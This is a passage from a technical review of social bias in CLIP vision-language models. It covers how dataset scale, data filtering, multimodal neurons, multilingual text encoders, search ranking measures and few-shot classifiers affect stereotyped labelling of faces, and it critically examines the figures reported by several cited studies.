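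The amount of training also differed. According to the models' names, the large LAION-2B model processed 32 billion examples during training, while 32 passes through LAION-400M come to about 13 billion. Google's experiments suggest that longer training alone can increase association bias. ViT-L/14 was also trained only once on each dataset, so the comparison can't show how much two runs on the same data would differ. The Chicago portraits closely resemble each other, so a small shift between the embeddings of "criminal" and "suspicious person" can change the labels of dozens of faces.

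Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, templates or model sizes could reverse the results. They argue that the test still matters because they made the most standard choices, used easy, controlled photographs, and could not avoid the harm. That is a good reason not to trust more data to remove offensive labels, but it doesn't establish that more data generally produces more of them.

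### First impressions of a face

People judge strangers' characters from their faces quickly and often wrongly, and they tend to agree with one another about who looks trustworthy. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested whether CLIP reproduces these impressions. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each of which at least 30 people had rated on 34 attributes. For each face and attribute, they took CLIP's similarity between the face and a description of the attribute, such as "someone who is outgoing", and subtracted its similarity between the face and a description of the opposite, such as "someone who is shy". They used Spearman's correlation to compare CLIP's ranking of the faces with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

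Of the 43 models they tested, 27 covered every combination of three architectures, three dataset sizes and three amounts of training. This separates the effect of dataset size from the effect of the amount of training, which Birhane and colleagues' comparison could not do. The table shows average correlations for some of the attributes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
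|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

CLIP learned visible attributes such as happiness from the smallest dataset, but its impressions of trustworthiness began to resemble people's only with 2 billion image-text pairs. LAION-2B's looser filter can't fully explain this difference, because models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION-2B showed no agreement with people about trustworthiness.

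Dataset size mattered less than how strongly the human raters agreed with each other. In a regression over all 27 models and 34 attributes, going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised the correlation by only about 0.08 on average. Attributes on which the raters agreed strongly were much more likely to appear in CLIP. Parameter count and training length had no detectable effect.

A high correlation here means that CLIP ranks faces as people do, not that the people it ranks highly are trustworthy. Like the association score, the correlation ignores the absolute size of the differences in similarity. But a company that used CLIP to search job applicants' photographs for "trustworthy" would get a ranking that somewhat resembles common prejudice, and that resemblance might make the results seem reasonable.

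Wolfe and colleagues found related impressions in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, an image generator that uses CLIP models to encode its prompts. A model trained on the human ratings scored the generator's pictures of White people as more electable and attractive than its pictures of Black people, with effect sizes of about 1. The generator also learned from its own training images, so the difference may not come from CLIP.

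### What filtering and composition change

In *Size ≠ Fairness*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and data source. The published version, *Data Matters Most*, concludes that the source of the data matters most and that larger models and datasets are not automatically fairer.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with many more models. They measured how closely 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets, associated different groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Their 26 tests covered race, gender and age, and included comparisons of flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. A positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as people's usually is.

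A regression then compared each family of datasets with Conceptual 12M, a small collection whose makers replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on DFN, a collection chosen by a neural network to improve accuracy, scored 0.61 higher on average. The difference was 0.35 for OpenAI's data and 0.33 for LAION's. Architecture, parameter count and dataset size had no significant effect.

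Two problems weaken the result for dataset size. Each dataset has a fixed size, so a regression that accounts for dataset family can detect an effect of size only within families that come in several sizes. The scores also combine harmless associations with social biases, so a model that learns more reliably that people like flowers and dislike wasps gets a higher score without treating anyone worse. In the test that compared pictures of Black and White people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the average score was negative, the opposite of the usual human bias, so a moderately higher score would mean less bias.

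Ghate and colleagues report that bias often rises with performance on 35 standard tasks, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Nearly all of the high values come from the flower and instrument tests. For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in the image-only test. For gender, the significant correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), meaning that better models associated women less strongly with pleasantness, relative to men. These results don't support a general rule that more accurate CLIP models are more prejudiced against people.

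*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tested 194 models and found that larger datasets and careful data selection helped. This seems to contradict the finding about filtered data, but the paper measured a different bias. It tested whether a model relies on misleading clues, such as a person's gender when it classifies hair colour, or the scenery when it classifies a type of car. The score is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, which in the hair test is usually blond men.

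On the car test, this score had almost no rank correlation with the number of parameters (0.05) and a moderate one with dataset size (0.41). Models trained on DFN-5B, a large version of the DFN data, had the highest average score on the hair test and the second highest on the car test, even though the DFN family had the highest bias in Ghate and colleagues' study. Models trained on another carefully selected collection averaged 78.7% on the car test, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. These averages cover different architectures, so data selection may not explain the whole gap.

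The two results are compatible because better data help a model only when the picture contains the answer. A larger or cleaner dataset includes more country cars on city streets and more blond men, so CLIP can learn to look at the car or the hair. No dataset can teach it which faces belong to criminals or trustworthy people, because faces don't reveal that. For such labels, a model that fits its captions more closely can only reproduce more accurately whatever the captions associate with each group.

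Dataset size and accuracy on objects are both poor predictors of how a CLIP model will label people. Filtering the training data to keep only well-matched image-caption pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the filter can score a caption calling a Black man a criminal as a good match. Changing which people appear with which words in the data addresses the cause more directly, but someone has to decide which associations to remove, and most of the largest occupation gaps remained in Google's experiments.

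## From associations in the embedding space to zero-shot search and labelling

A zero-shot classifier or search tool uses CLIP's embeddings without further training, so the associations CLIP learned from captions can appear directly in the results. How strongly they appear depends on which texts and images the tool compares and on how many results it returns.

### Neurons that respond to ideas

Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of individual neurons, the units that make up a neural network, in the image encoder of a ResNet version of CLIP. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most strongly, and they adjusted the pixels of artificial images step by step to activate it as much as possible. One neuron, described in OpenAI's summary *Multimodal neurons*, responds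 to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

Some neurons combined ideas in offensive ways. One responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. A "Middle East" neuron was also associated with terrorism, and an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America.

A shared neuron can affect a label because it feeds into the image embedding. If the first of these neurons adds 0.01 to a photograph's similarity to "gorilla", that label becomes about 2.7 times as probable relative to labels the neuron doesn't affect, whether a gorilla or a dark-skinned person activated it. Other neurons distinguish people from gorillas, so this neuron doesn't decide the label alone.

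The neurons can't directly explain the non-human labels in OpenAI's face test, which used a different version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. Inspecting neurons one by one can reveal a bias, but it can't rule one out because it can miss associations. The researchers found that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, yet they found no San Francisco neuron. They believe the information is spread across the network in some other way.

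Because the neurons respond to written words as well as to objects, text in a picture can override the rest of it. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding that string to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten text in photographs often fooled the model too. In a system that labels people, a word on a T-shirt or poster could therefore change someone's label.

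OpenAI expected the offensive associations to remain in systems built on CLIP, "whether fine-tuned or used zero-shot".

### Which faces CLIP associates with "we"

Psychologists have found that Americans tend to associate being American with being White, even when they say all groups should be treated equally. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) adapted some of the psychologists' tests to CLIP's ViT-B/32 and two similar models. It used neutral-expression portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers all lived in the United States when they took part.

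One test compared the portraits with eight words for an in-group, such as "we", "ours" and "familiar", and eight for an out-group, such as "they", "theirs" and "other". Another used the phrase "a photo of someone who is patriotic". The table shows CLIP's effect sizes. A positive number means that CLIP associates White people more strongly with the in-group words or with patriotism.

| Groups compared | "We" words against "they" words | "Patriotic" |
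|---|---|---|
| White and Asian | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| White and Latino | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| White and Black | −0.01 | 0.52 |

CLIP showed no difference between Black and White people on the first test but a medium difference on the patriotism test, so its associations don't form a single scale from "American" to "foreign". The results also vary by model. SLIP, which was trained on only 15 million image-text pairs, associated Latino people more strongly with "we" than it did White people (−0.49).

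Wolfe and Caliskan also ran a kind of search, using 108 portraits from each of the four groups. For each US state, they ranked all 432 portraits by their similarity to "a photo of someone who lives in" that state and counted how many of the closest 108 came from each group. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections of portraits. Across the states, the share of Black portraits correlated at 0.90 with the Black share of the population, and the correlations for the other groups were between 0.75 and 0.84.

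The search overrepresented Black and Asian people and underrepresented White people relative to census figures. Wolfe and Caliskan take this as a sign that the model reflects both population and attitudes about identity. But the study's design produces at least part of the gap. Only a quarter of the portraits showed White people, so a random ranking would have returned about 25% White portraits for each state, which is below the White share of nearly every state's population.

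They then tested the image generator VQGAN-CLIP, which starts from a picture and changes it step by step to raise CLIP's similarity between the picture and a prompt. With the prompt "an American person" and a Chicago portrait as the starting picture, the generator lightened the skin of people in all four groups. For Black people, the brightness of a patch of forehead rose by 35%. They used CLIP without retraining it, but the generator had been trained on paintings, so some of the lightening may come from that training rather than from CLIP.

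Wolfe and Caliskan studied markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from what people assume. They found that CLIP marked the race, gender and age of people from underrepresented groups but left these characteristics unmarked for White, male and middle-aged people. This supports the idea that the label "White" fits White faces poorly because captions seldom mention that someone is White.

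A weak "White" label may also explain a result in Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*. CLIP tended to give multiracial faces the minority group's label, which the researchers connect with hypodescent, the American practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. But if "White" fits everyone poorly, "Black" or "Asian" will often fit a multiracial face better, even if CLIP has learned nothing about status.

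In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models for sexual objectification, which means treating women and girls as bodies rather than as people with thoughts and feelings. They found this bias in models trained on web data.

### From small gaps to lopsided search results

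Labelling and search use the same similarities, but labelling picks the closest of several texts for one picture, while search ranks many pictures by their similarity to one text. Suppose a photograph of a woman has a similarity of 0.24 to "doctor" and 0.22 to "nurse", and a photograph of a man has 0.26 and 0.23. CLIP labels both people "doctor", but the man comes first in a search for either word. Raising a picture's similarity to every label by the same amount doesn't change its label, but can move it up in a search for any of them. CLIP can therefore label men and women equally well and still rank men higher in searches.

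A search also shows only the top of the ranking, where a modest difference in averages has a much larger effect. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of images of men and women, their similarities to "doctor" are normally distributed, and the average for men is half a standard deviation higher. Men then make up 60% of the top half of the ranking, 71% of the top tenth, 80% of the top hundredth and 85% of the top thousandth. Psychologists would call this a medium effect size, but it can leave very few women on the first page of results from a large collection.

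*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* tested searches like this with 374 words in ten categories, including crime, health, occupation, politics and religion. The researchers took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of those GPT-3.5 suggested. They put each word into a template, such as "a photo of a terrorist", and retrieved the 100 closest pictures from FairFace's training set, roughly the top thousandth.

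CLIP retrieved mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men for "terrorist". With an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, more than half of the pictures retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women. An equal share for each of FairFace's 14 combinations of race and gender would have been about 7%. The same model retrieved pictures of White men for "CEO".

The researchers also calculated an effect size for each word by comparing one group's average similarity to the word with everyone else's. In the OpenCLIP model, the effect size for "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces was 1.05. If the similarities were normally distributed, a group with this effect size that made up a seventh of the collection would fill more than 80% of the top thousandth, so the lopsided result is about what we would expect from the embeddings.

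Other associations in the study are weaker than they sound. The paper lists the highest-scoring word in each category for each group. The top crime words include "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). A word can rank highest even if no word in the category is strongly associated with the group. The top political word for Black people, "populist", scored −0.07, which means it was slightly more associated with everyone else. The result for "terrorist" is much better evidence of a stereotype than the one for "gang-related".

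The study compared four CLIP models by how evenly the groups shared the 100 results. Gender was most uneven for occupations, and race was most uneven for religion, politics and education. The OpenCLIP model was the most even of the four by race and the least even by gender. A model that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias was the most even by gender but the least even by race. Its architecture differed from that of the OpenAI model in the comparison, so the alteration may not account for the whole difference. How these models rank from least to most biased depends on which bias matters to the developer.

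### Measuring skew in search results

The usual measure of unevenness in search results is MaxSkew. For each group g among the top k results,

skew(g) = ln (share of g in the top k / expected share of g)

MaxSkew is the largest skew among the groups. Suppose a search for "CEO" returns eight men and two women from a collection that is half men and half women. The skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.47. A value of zero means that every group has its expected share. Researchers usually average MaxSkew over many searches.

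MaxSkew depends on the expected share of each group, which the evaluator chooses. If 80% of the people in the collection are men and eight of ten results show men, MaxSkew is zero when the expected shares match the collection, but 0.47 when they are equal for men and women. Someone searching a company's staff photographs may want results that match the collection, while someone searching for stock pictures of a CEO may want equal numbers of men and women.

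MaxSkew's maximum also depends on the number of groups. It is ln 2, or 0.69, for two equal groups and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven, so a higher value for race than for gender doesn't mean that the racial bias is worse. And because the measure uses only the most overrepresented group, it can stay low even when another group is missing from the results. If one of seven equal groups never appears and the other six share the results equally, MaxSkew is only ln(7/6), or 0.15.

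Chance raises the score as well. Ten people drawn at random from equal numbers of men and women include exactly five of each only about a quarter of the time. Every other draw gives a MaxSkew above zero, so the average over many short lists is positive even for an unbiased search. A fair comparison of two models has to use the same number of results for both.

### Do biased embeddings predict biased results?

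Ghate and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this question, in a separate paper from their comparison of 131 models. They measured bias in the embeddings and in the search results for the same items and checked whether the two were correlated. They tested CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 and a third model, BLIP-2, using portraits of people from six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women).

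Their main experiment with faces worked as follows:

1. Take 1,000 portraits from one group, for example Black women.
2. For each portrait, compare its similarities to the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant words in a list of about 20,000 that people had rated. The effect size is the portrait's intrinsic bias score.
3. Search the whole list for the 500 words closest to the portrait, and average people's ratings of those words. This is the downstream score.
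4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the two scores over the 1,000 portraits.

The words appeared in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy." A high correlation means the faces closest to the most pleasant words also retrieve the most pleasant results overall.

Three further experiments varied the queries and the search targets. Some used OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes with human ratings of pleasantness. The table shows the correlations averaged over all groups and models.

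| Searching with | Searching for | Downstream score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face | Rated words | Pleasantness of the words | 0.81 |
| A label such as "Black woman" | Rated photographs | Pleasantness of the photographs | 0.78 |
| A rated photograph | Group labels | Share of labels for one group | 0.91 |
| A rated word | Faces | Share of faces from one group | 0.78 |

The paper's headline figure is an average correlation of 0.83 over 114 analyses. Of these, 42 were baselines that didn't test for a social bias but checked, for example, whether pleasant photographs retrieved pleasant words, or whether faces of Black women retrieved labels for Black women. The average barely changes without them, at 0.82 for the four experiments in the table.

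Correlations also tended to be higher in the larger CLIP model. For portraits of White women, the correlation was 0.78 in ViT-B/32 and 0.88 in ViT-L/14. Comparing two CLIP models isn't enough to establish Ghate and colleagues' conclusion that bias propagates more as models grow. The larger model also had a higher correlation in the baseline with ordinary photographs, at 0.88 against 0.80. It may simply match pictures with pleasant and unpleasant words more consistently, which would raise the correlation for faces without widening the differences between groups.

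### What the correlation leaves open

The two scores come from the same cosine similarities, so they were likely to agree. Suppose the similarity between a face x and a word w is roughly

s(x, w) = m(w) + b(x) × r(w)

where r(w) is how pleasant people find the word, m(w) is how close the word is to faces in general, and b(x) is how much this face favours pleasant words. A larger b(x) raises the intrinsic score, because it widens the gap between the pleasant and the unpleasant words. It also moves pleasant words up the ranking, which raises the downstream score. The 50 words that set the intrinsic score even belong to the list that the researchers then search.

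Ghate and colleagues anticipated this objection, pointing out that the correlations differ considerably between groups, which a purely mechanical link would not explain. When BLIP-2 searched for photographs using group labels, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. The result is somewhat informative, since the 50 extreme words might not have predicted the ranking of the other 20,000. But the differences between groups could also arise because similarities are noisier for some groups, or because the items in some groups vary less.

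Like the correlations for first impressions of faces, this one doesn't measure how large the bias is. Suppose the average rating of the retrieved words ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 across faces in one model, and from 0.49 to 0.51 in another. If these averages put the faces in the same order as each model's intrinsic scores, both models have a correlation of 1, although the range is 20 times as wide in the first.

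The researchers calculated each correlation within a single group, so it also doesn't compare one group with another. If every Black woman's portrait retrieved words that were less pleasant by the same amount, the correlation for Black women would stay the same. The researchers did find differences between groups in the embeddings. On a standardised scale combining the tests on portraits and on group labels, Black women scored −1.43, Black men −1.31, White men and women about 0.45, and Asian women 1.21. The 131-model study found the opposite order for pictures of Black and White people on average, so this order may not hold for other models and photographs.

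A developer therefore can't tell from these results whether switching to a model with a lower bias score would make the search fairer. To test that, researchers would need to measure both kinds of bias in many models and compare the models. Ghate and colleagues tested three models and calculated their correlations across the faces or texts within each one.

They acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish causality. In a zero-shot search, however, the embeddings clearly cause the results, because the program calculates the ranking from them alone. It is uncertain whether a given bias score captures the features of the embeddings that matter for a given task. The pleasantness scores, which came from three models including ViT-L/14, put Black people lowest. Those scores would have predicted the wrong order in OpenAI's face test, where ViT-L/14 gave crime-related labels to White faces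 more often than to Black faces.

Researchers disagree about how much intrinsic scores matter. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, note that many studies found bias in embeddings that did not always carry over to the task, while others reply that this can't be ruled out. According to Ghate and colleagues, most of the earlier studies they reviewed retrained the model for its task, which zero-shot systems don't do, and retraining can add new associations or weaken old ones.

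### Changing the text encoder

A zero-shot result depends on the text encoder as much as on the image encoder, and several multilingual versions of CLIP replace the text encoder. NLLB-CLIP, for example, keeps the image encoder of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 unchanged but takes its text encoder from a translation model that covers about 200 languages. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested NLLB-CLIP, M-CLIP and CAPIVARA-CLIP in ten languages.

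The clearest result is that the three models gave non-human labels to FairFace portraits more often when the labels were in Xhosa, a language of southern Africa with few captions on the web. The rates were between 0.05% and 0.39% in English and between 2.3% and 4.4% in Xhosa. They were also higher in Xhosa on a second collection of faces. Since the pictures were the same, the difference must come from the words. If a text encoder handles a language poorly, the harmless labels may no longer match the faces better than the insulting ones do. Mistranslated labels could have had the same effect, since the researchers translated them with a language model and checked only a few. In either case, a developer who tested only the English labels would have missed the problem.

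Al Sahili and colleagues also compared how closely the models associated different racial groups with words about warmth, such as "trustworthy" and "friendly". They define their score, "max skew", as the difference between two groups' average similarities divided by the smaller average, then averaged over all pairs of groups. This is different from the MaxSkew used for search results. In English, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 0.25, M-CLIP 2.24, CAPIVARA-CLIP 2.74 and NLLB-CLIP 4.49.

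Scores this high are hard to interpret. Typical CLIP similarities of 0.20 and 0.21 would give a score of only 0.05. A score above 4 suggests that some of the averages were close to zero, where a small difference produces a large ratio, or that the score is based on something else, such as how often each group received a label. The score for warmth was no higher in Xhosa than in English for any of the three multilingual models, so it doesn't follow the pattern of the non-human labels.

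Some of the paper's other figures conflict. The text gives 2.58 as NLLB-CLIP's gender score for crime words, but the full table lists it as the race score. The abstract reports that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart. But in the same table, NLLB-CLIP's English gender scores on FairFace are lower than ViT-L/14's for words about crime and power, and about the same for warmth. The study is good evidence that bias can change with the language, but not that multilingual models are always more biased.

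The two encoders of a single CLIP model can also have different biases. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) tested each encoder separately for associations, comparing texts with texts and pictures with pictures. The image encoder significantly associated men with careers and women with family. In the text encoder, the significant results concerned race and science. The science result was large and negative, which means words for women were closer to science and words for men were closer to the liberal arts, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The image encoder's result on the same test was small, positive and not significant.

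Even together, the two results don't predict whether a search for "scientist" would return more men or more women, because a search compares text with images and neither test made that comparison.

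## Few-shot classifiers, fine-tuned models and filters built on CLIP

A linear probe doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so a text label that fits one group badly can't cause errors. But the training examples can introduce bias, and the probe still classifies each picture using only CLIP's embedding of it.

### How examples replace the label text

A zero-shot classifier and a linear probe use the same kind of formula. Each gives a class c the score

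score(c) = w(c) · u

where u is the picture's embedding, w(c) is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. In a zero-shot classifier, w(c) is the embedding of the label sentence. A linear probe learns w(c) from labelled pictures, adjusting the weights to make the correct classes more probable. On FairFace, this was enough to recognise most of the White faces that the word "White" had missed.

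Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 for hospital scrubs and −1 for a white coat, and the second is 2 for a woman and −2 for a man. A developer wants to tell nurses from doctors, and in her training pictures every nurse wears scrubs and every doctor wears a white coat. The simplest probe uses half the difference between the average nurse and doctor embeddings as its weights, and a positive score means "nurse". The table shows how the probe scores a new picture of a male nurse in scrubs, whose embedding is (1, −2).

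| Share of women among her nurses and of men among her doctors | Weights | Score of the male nurse | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (1, 2) | −3 | Doctor |
| Three quarters | (1, 1) | −1 | Doctor |
| Half | (1, 0) | 1 | Nurse |

The developer's examples are skewed, but CLIP's features determine how much harm the skew does. If the embedding marked gender with only 0.5 and −0.5, the male nurse would score 0.75 and be classified correctly even with the most skewed examples. Logistic regression starts in the same direction as this simple probe. With enough training, it would correct the second row, because some of her pictures contradict the weights, but not the first, because none of her pictures shows a male nurse.

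Small sets of pictures are often skewed by chance. If half of all nurses were women, four random pictures of nurses would include exactly two women only 37.5% of the time.

An adapter keeps the label text but changes the picture's embedding before comparing the two. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, describe a common version, a small network with two layers:

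f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ u)

The matrix W₁ compresses the embedding, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ expands the result to its original length. The classifier then compares f(u) with the label embeddings as a zero-shot classifier would. Training on the examples changes only the two matrices, not CLIP itself. For one CLIP model, this meant training about 263,000 numbers, roughly 1% as many as in a standard ResNet-50 network.

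### The drop from zero-shot to few-shot

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI found that a linear probe needed four examples per class to match zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on 20 datasets, and did worse with one or two. On ImageNet, the probe needed 16 examples per class.

The number of labelled examples needed to match CLIP's classification from label text alone varied widely between tasks. OpenAI estimated a median of 5.4 examples per class. One example per class was enough to beat the label text on flowers and satellite pictures, but a dataset of faces labelled with emotions needed an estimated 184.

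OpenAI's explanation is that a label specifies the concept directly, while a classifier has to infer it from the examples. With only one or two photographs of nurses, a classifier could mistake a corridor in the background, or the nurses' hairstyle, age, race or gender, for what defines the class. People seem to learn better from so few examples. When five volunteers sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds, one sample picture per breed raised their average accuracy from 54% to 76%.

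OpenAI also tried to combine the two sources of information by penalising the probe for moving away from the zero-shot weights. The best penalty was often so large that the probe hardly moved, so the result was essentially the zero-shot classifier, with whatever bias its labels carried.

Training on many examples can improve accuracy on one dataset but not on others. A probe trained on all of ImageNet's training pictures scored 9.2 percentage points higher on ImageNet than zero-shot CLIP, but its average accuracy on seven other datasets with similar objects was slightly lower. On artistic renditions of the objects, it was 4.7 points lower. The researchers asked whether the probe had gained accuracy by exploiting accidental patterns in ImageNet, but could not answer confidently.

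### When inherited bias survives training

One hypothesis is that bias inherited from a pre-trained model matters most when the new examples are few or skewed. This would reconcile two equally plausible ideas, that new examples overwrite the model's bias and that biased features lead to biased answers. The main experiments behind the hypothesis used models other than CLIP, so they are evidence about the mechanism but not about the size of the effect in CLIP.

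Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a mathematical reason why bias can survive. Suppose a developer continues training a logistic classifier with weights w on new examples. Each example x with correct answer y (0 or 1) changes the weights by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ(w · x) is the probability that the classifier currently gives to answer 1. Every change is a multiple of some example, so training can only move the weights in directions that the examples span. With fewer examples than numbers in the embedding, some directions are out of reach, and the weights there keep their old values. If the old classifier relied on a feature that the new examples never vary, it will go on relying on it.

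To test this in image models, the researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and trained a ResNet-18 on them. They then adapted the model to other datasets that had no yellow squares. Adding a square to a test picture still often turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer, as a linear probe does, than when they retrained the whole network. Spreading squares evenly across the new classes removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

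Another experiment tested a social bias by first training a model on 5,000 young faces, 80% of them women, and 5,000 old faces, 80% of them men. After the model was adapted to a set of women only, half young and half old, it still tended to call men old and women young, even when the whole network was retrained. Adding men to the new set did not remove the bias from a model with fixed features. The main text describes this set as half men, but the appendix says the set used for the plot was 80% women, so the result may not show that a fully balanced set fails.

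Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, where they retrained every layer. They first trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women, which gave it features with a strong gender signal, and trained three control models on less gendered tasks such as detecting hats. They then trained all four to detect 11 other attributes from 1,024 celebrity photographs each. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in false positives, such as reporting eye bags on someone who has none.

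The gendered model ended up more biased than the controls for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags) and no more biased for the other seven. Inherited bias had more effect when the attribute was correlated with one gender in the examples, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. The same two conditions caused the probe's errors in the nurse example. The gendered and control models became equally biased after about 512 pictures for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for eye bags.

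Small changes to the training examples helped a lot. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and the model MoCo wrongly detected eye bags on men far more often than on women. The table shows the effect of raising women's share in the 1,024 training pictures without changing the test pictures. A higher AUC means better detection.

| Women among training pictures with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positives (percentage points) |
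|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 |

A developer who can't collect new pictures can give more weight to the rarer pictures they already have. This also reduced the gap, though by less, from 45 points to 34 and then to 17.

Wang and Russakovsky think that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. If so, the pessimistic result from Salman and colleagues is more relevant to CLIP, since probes and adapters leave its encoder unchanged. However, a yellow square is an artificial bias, and a large model's embeddings may separate gender from age or occupation better than those of a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 faces.

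Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that the examples used for fine-tuning affected a classifier's bias far more than the pre-trained model did. They trained RoBERTa, an English language model, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The finished classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Reducing the bias in RoBERTa's embeddings before this training barely changed the result, and a version with no pre-training had nearly the same pattern of errors across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). With so many examples, the classifier could learn the bias from the biographies alone.

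Inherited bias did matter in their second task, detecting toxic comments, when the researchers removed from the training data every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay". Without pre-training, the model's pattern of bias then had a correlation of only 0.09 with the original pattern. With pre-training, the correlation was 0.93, and the model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. As with the age classifier trained only on women, the examples left out a group, so they could not correct what the classifier had inherited about it.

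Balancing the training set by gender was less effective for text than for pictures. Using equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the errors, perhaps because other words in a biography also indicate gender. A developer therefore still has to test the finished classifier on each group, even when the training set has equal numbers of men and women.

### Blond men and birds on the wrong background

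Zhang and Ré tested CLIP itself on pictures with misleading cues. In the Waterbirds dataset, land birds and waterbirds are placed on backgrounds of land or water. The training set has 1,057 pictures of waterbirds on water but only 56 of waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the training set has 22,880 pictures of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men.

A classifier can score well on average by relying on the water or the person's gender. For two CLIP models, the table therefore gives each classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst (worst-group accuracy), with average accuracy in brackets. All the trained methods used the full training sets, so these are not few-shot results.

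| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 (92.2) | 25.7 (87.3) | 74.0 (81.9) | 62.1 (71.9) |
| Linear probe | 7.9 (93.5) | 65.9 (97.6) | 11.9 (94.7) | 28.3 (94.7) |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 (96.0) | 78.4 (97.8) | 36.1 (94.2) | 36.7 (94.2) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 (89.4) | 86.9 (96.2) | 90.0 (90.7) | 84.6 (90.4) |

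On CelebA, training a linear probe raised ResNet-50's average accuracy by 13 percentage points but lowered its worst-group accuracy by 62 points. The worst group is almost certainly blond men, who are so rare in the dataset that the probe can misclassify nearly all of them with little effect on the average. Since zero-shot CLIP did much better on its own worst group, most of this bias must come from the training examples. Training on thousands of examples didn't prevent this bias, because they were skewed as a small set might be.

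The failure doesn't mean that the embeddings lack the necessary information. The contrastive adapter in the last row uses the same embeddings and reaches 90.0%. Zhang and Ré's method for training it has three steps:

1. Run the zero-shot classifier on the training pictures and note which ones it gets wrong.
2. Match each of these with pictures of the same class that it gets right, and with the most similar pictures of other classes.
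3. Train the adapter to bring the first kind of pair together and push the second kind apart, while keeping pictures close to their correct labels.

On CelebA, the method would move the embedding of a blond man whom zero-shot CLIP fails to recognise as blond towards those of blond women whom it does recognise. Training doesn't require gender labels, but the researchers used group labels on separate pictures to choose the method's settings. Its average accuracy is also somewhat lower than the probe's. On Waterbirds, with only 100 training pictures, one of them from the smallest group, its worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above the zero-shot figure.

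Two other datasets help to separate the effect of skewed examples from that of training itself. In one, each class contained several kinds of animal in nearly equal numbers, and the linear probe raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 6.0% to 53.3%. The other mixed pictures from two sources very unequally, yet worst-group accuracy still rose from 39.1% to 51.3%. Skewed examples can therefore be harmless if the imbalance doesn't create a shortcut for the classifier.

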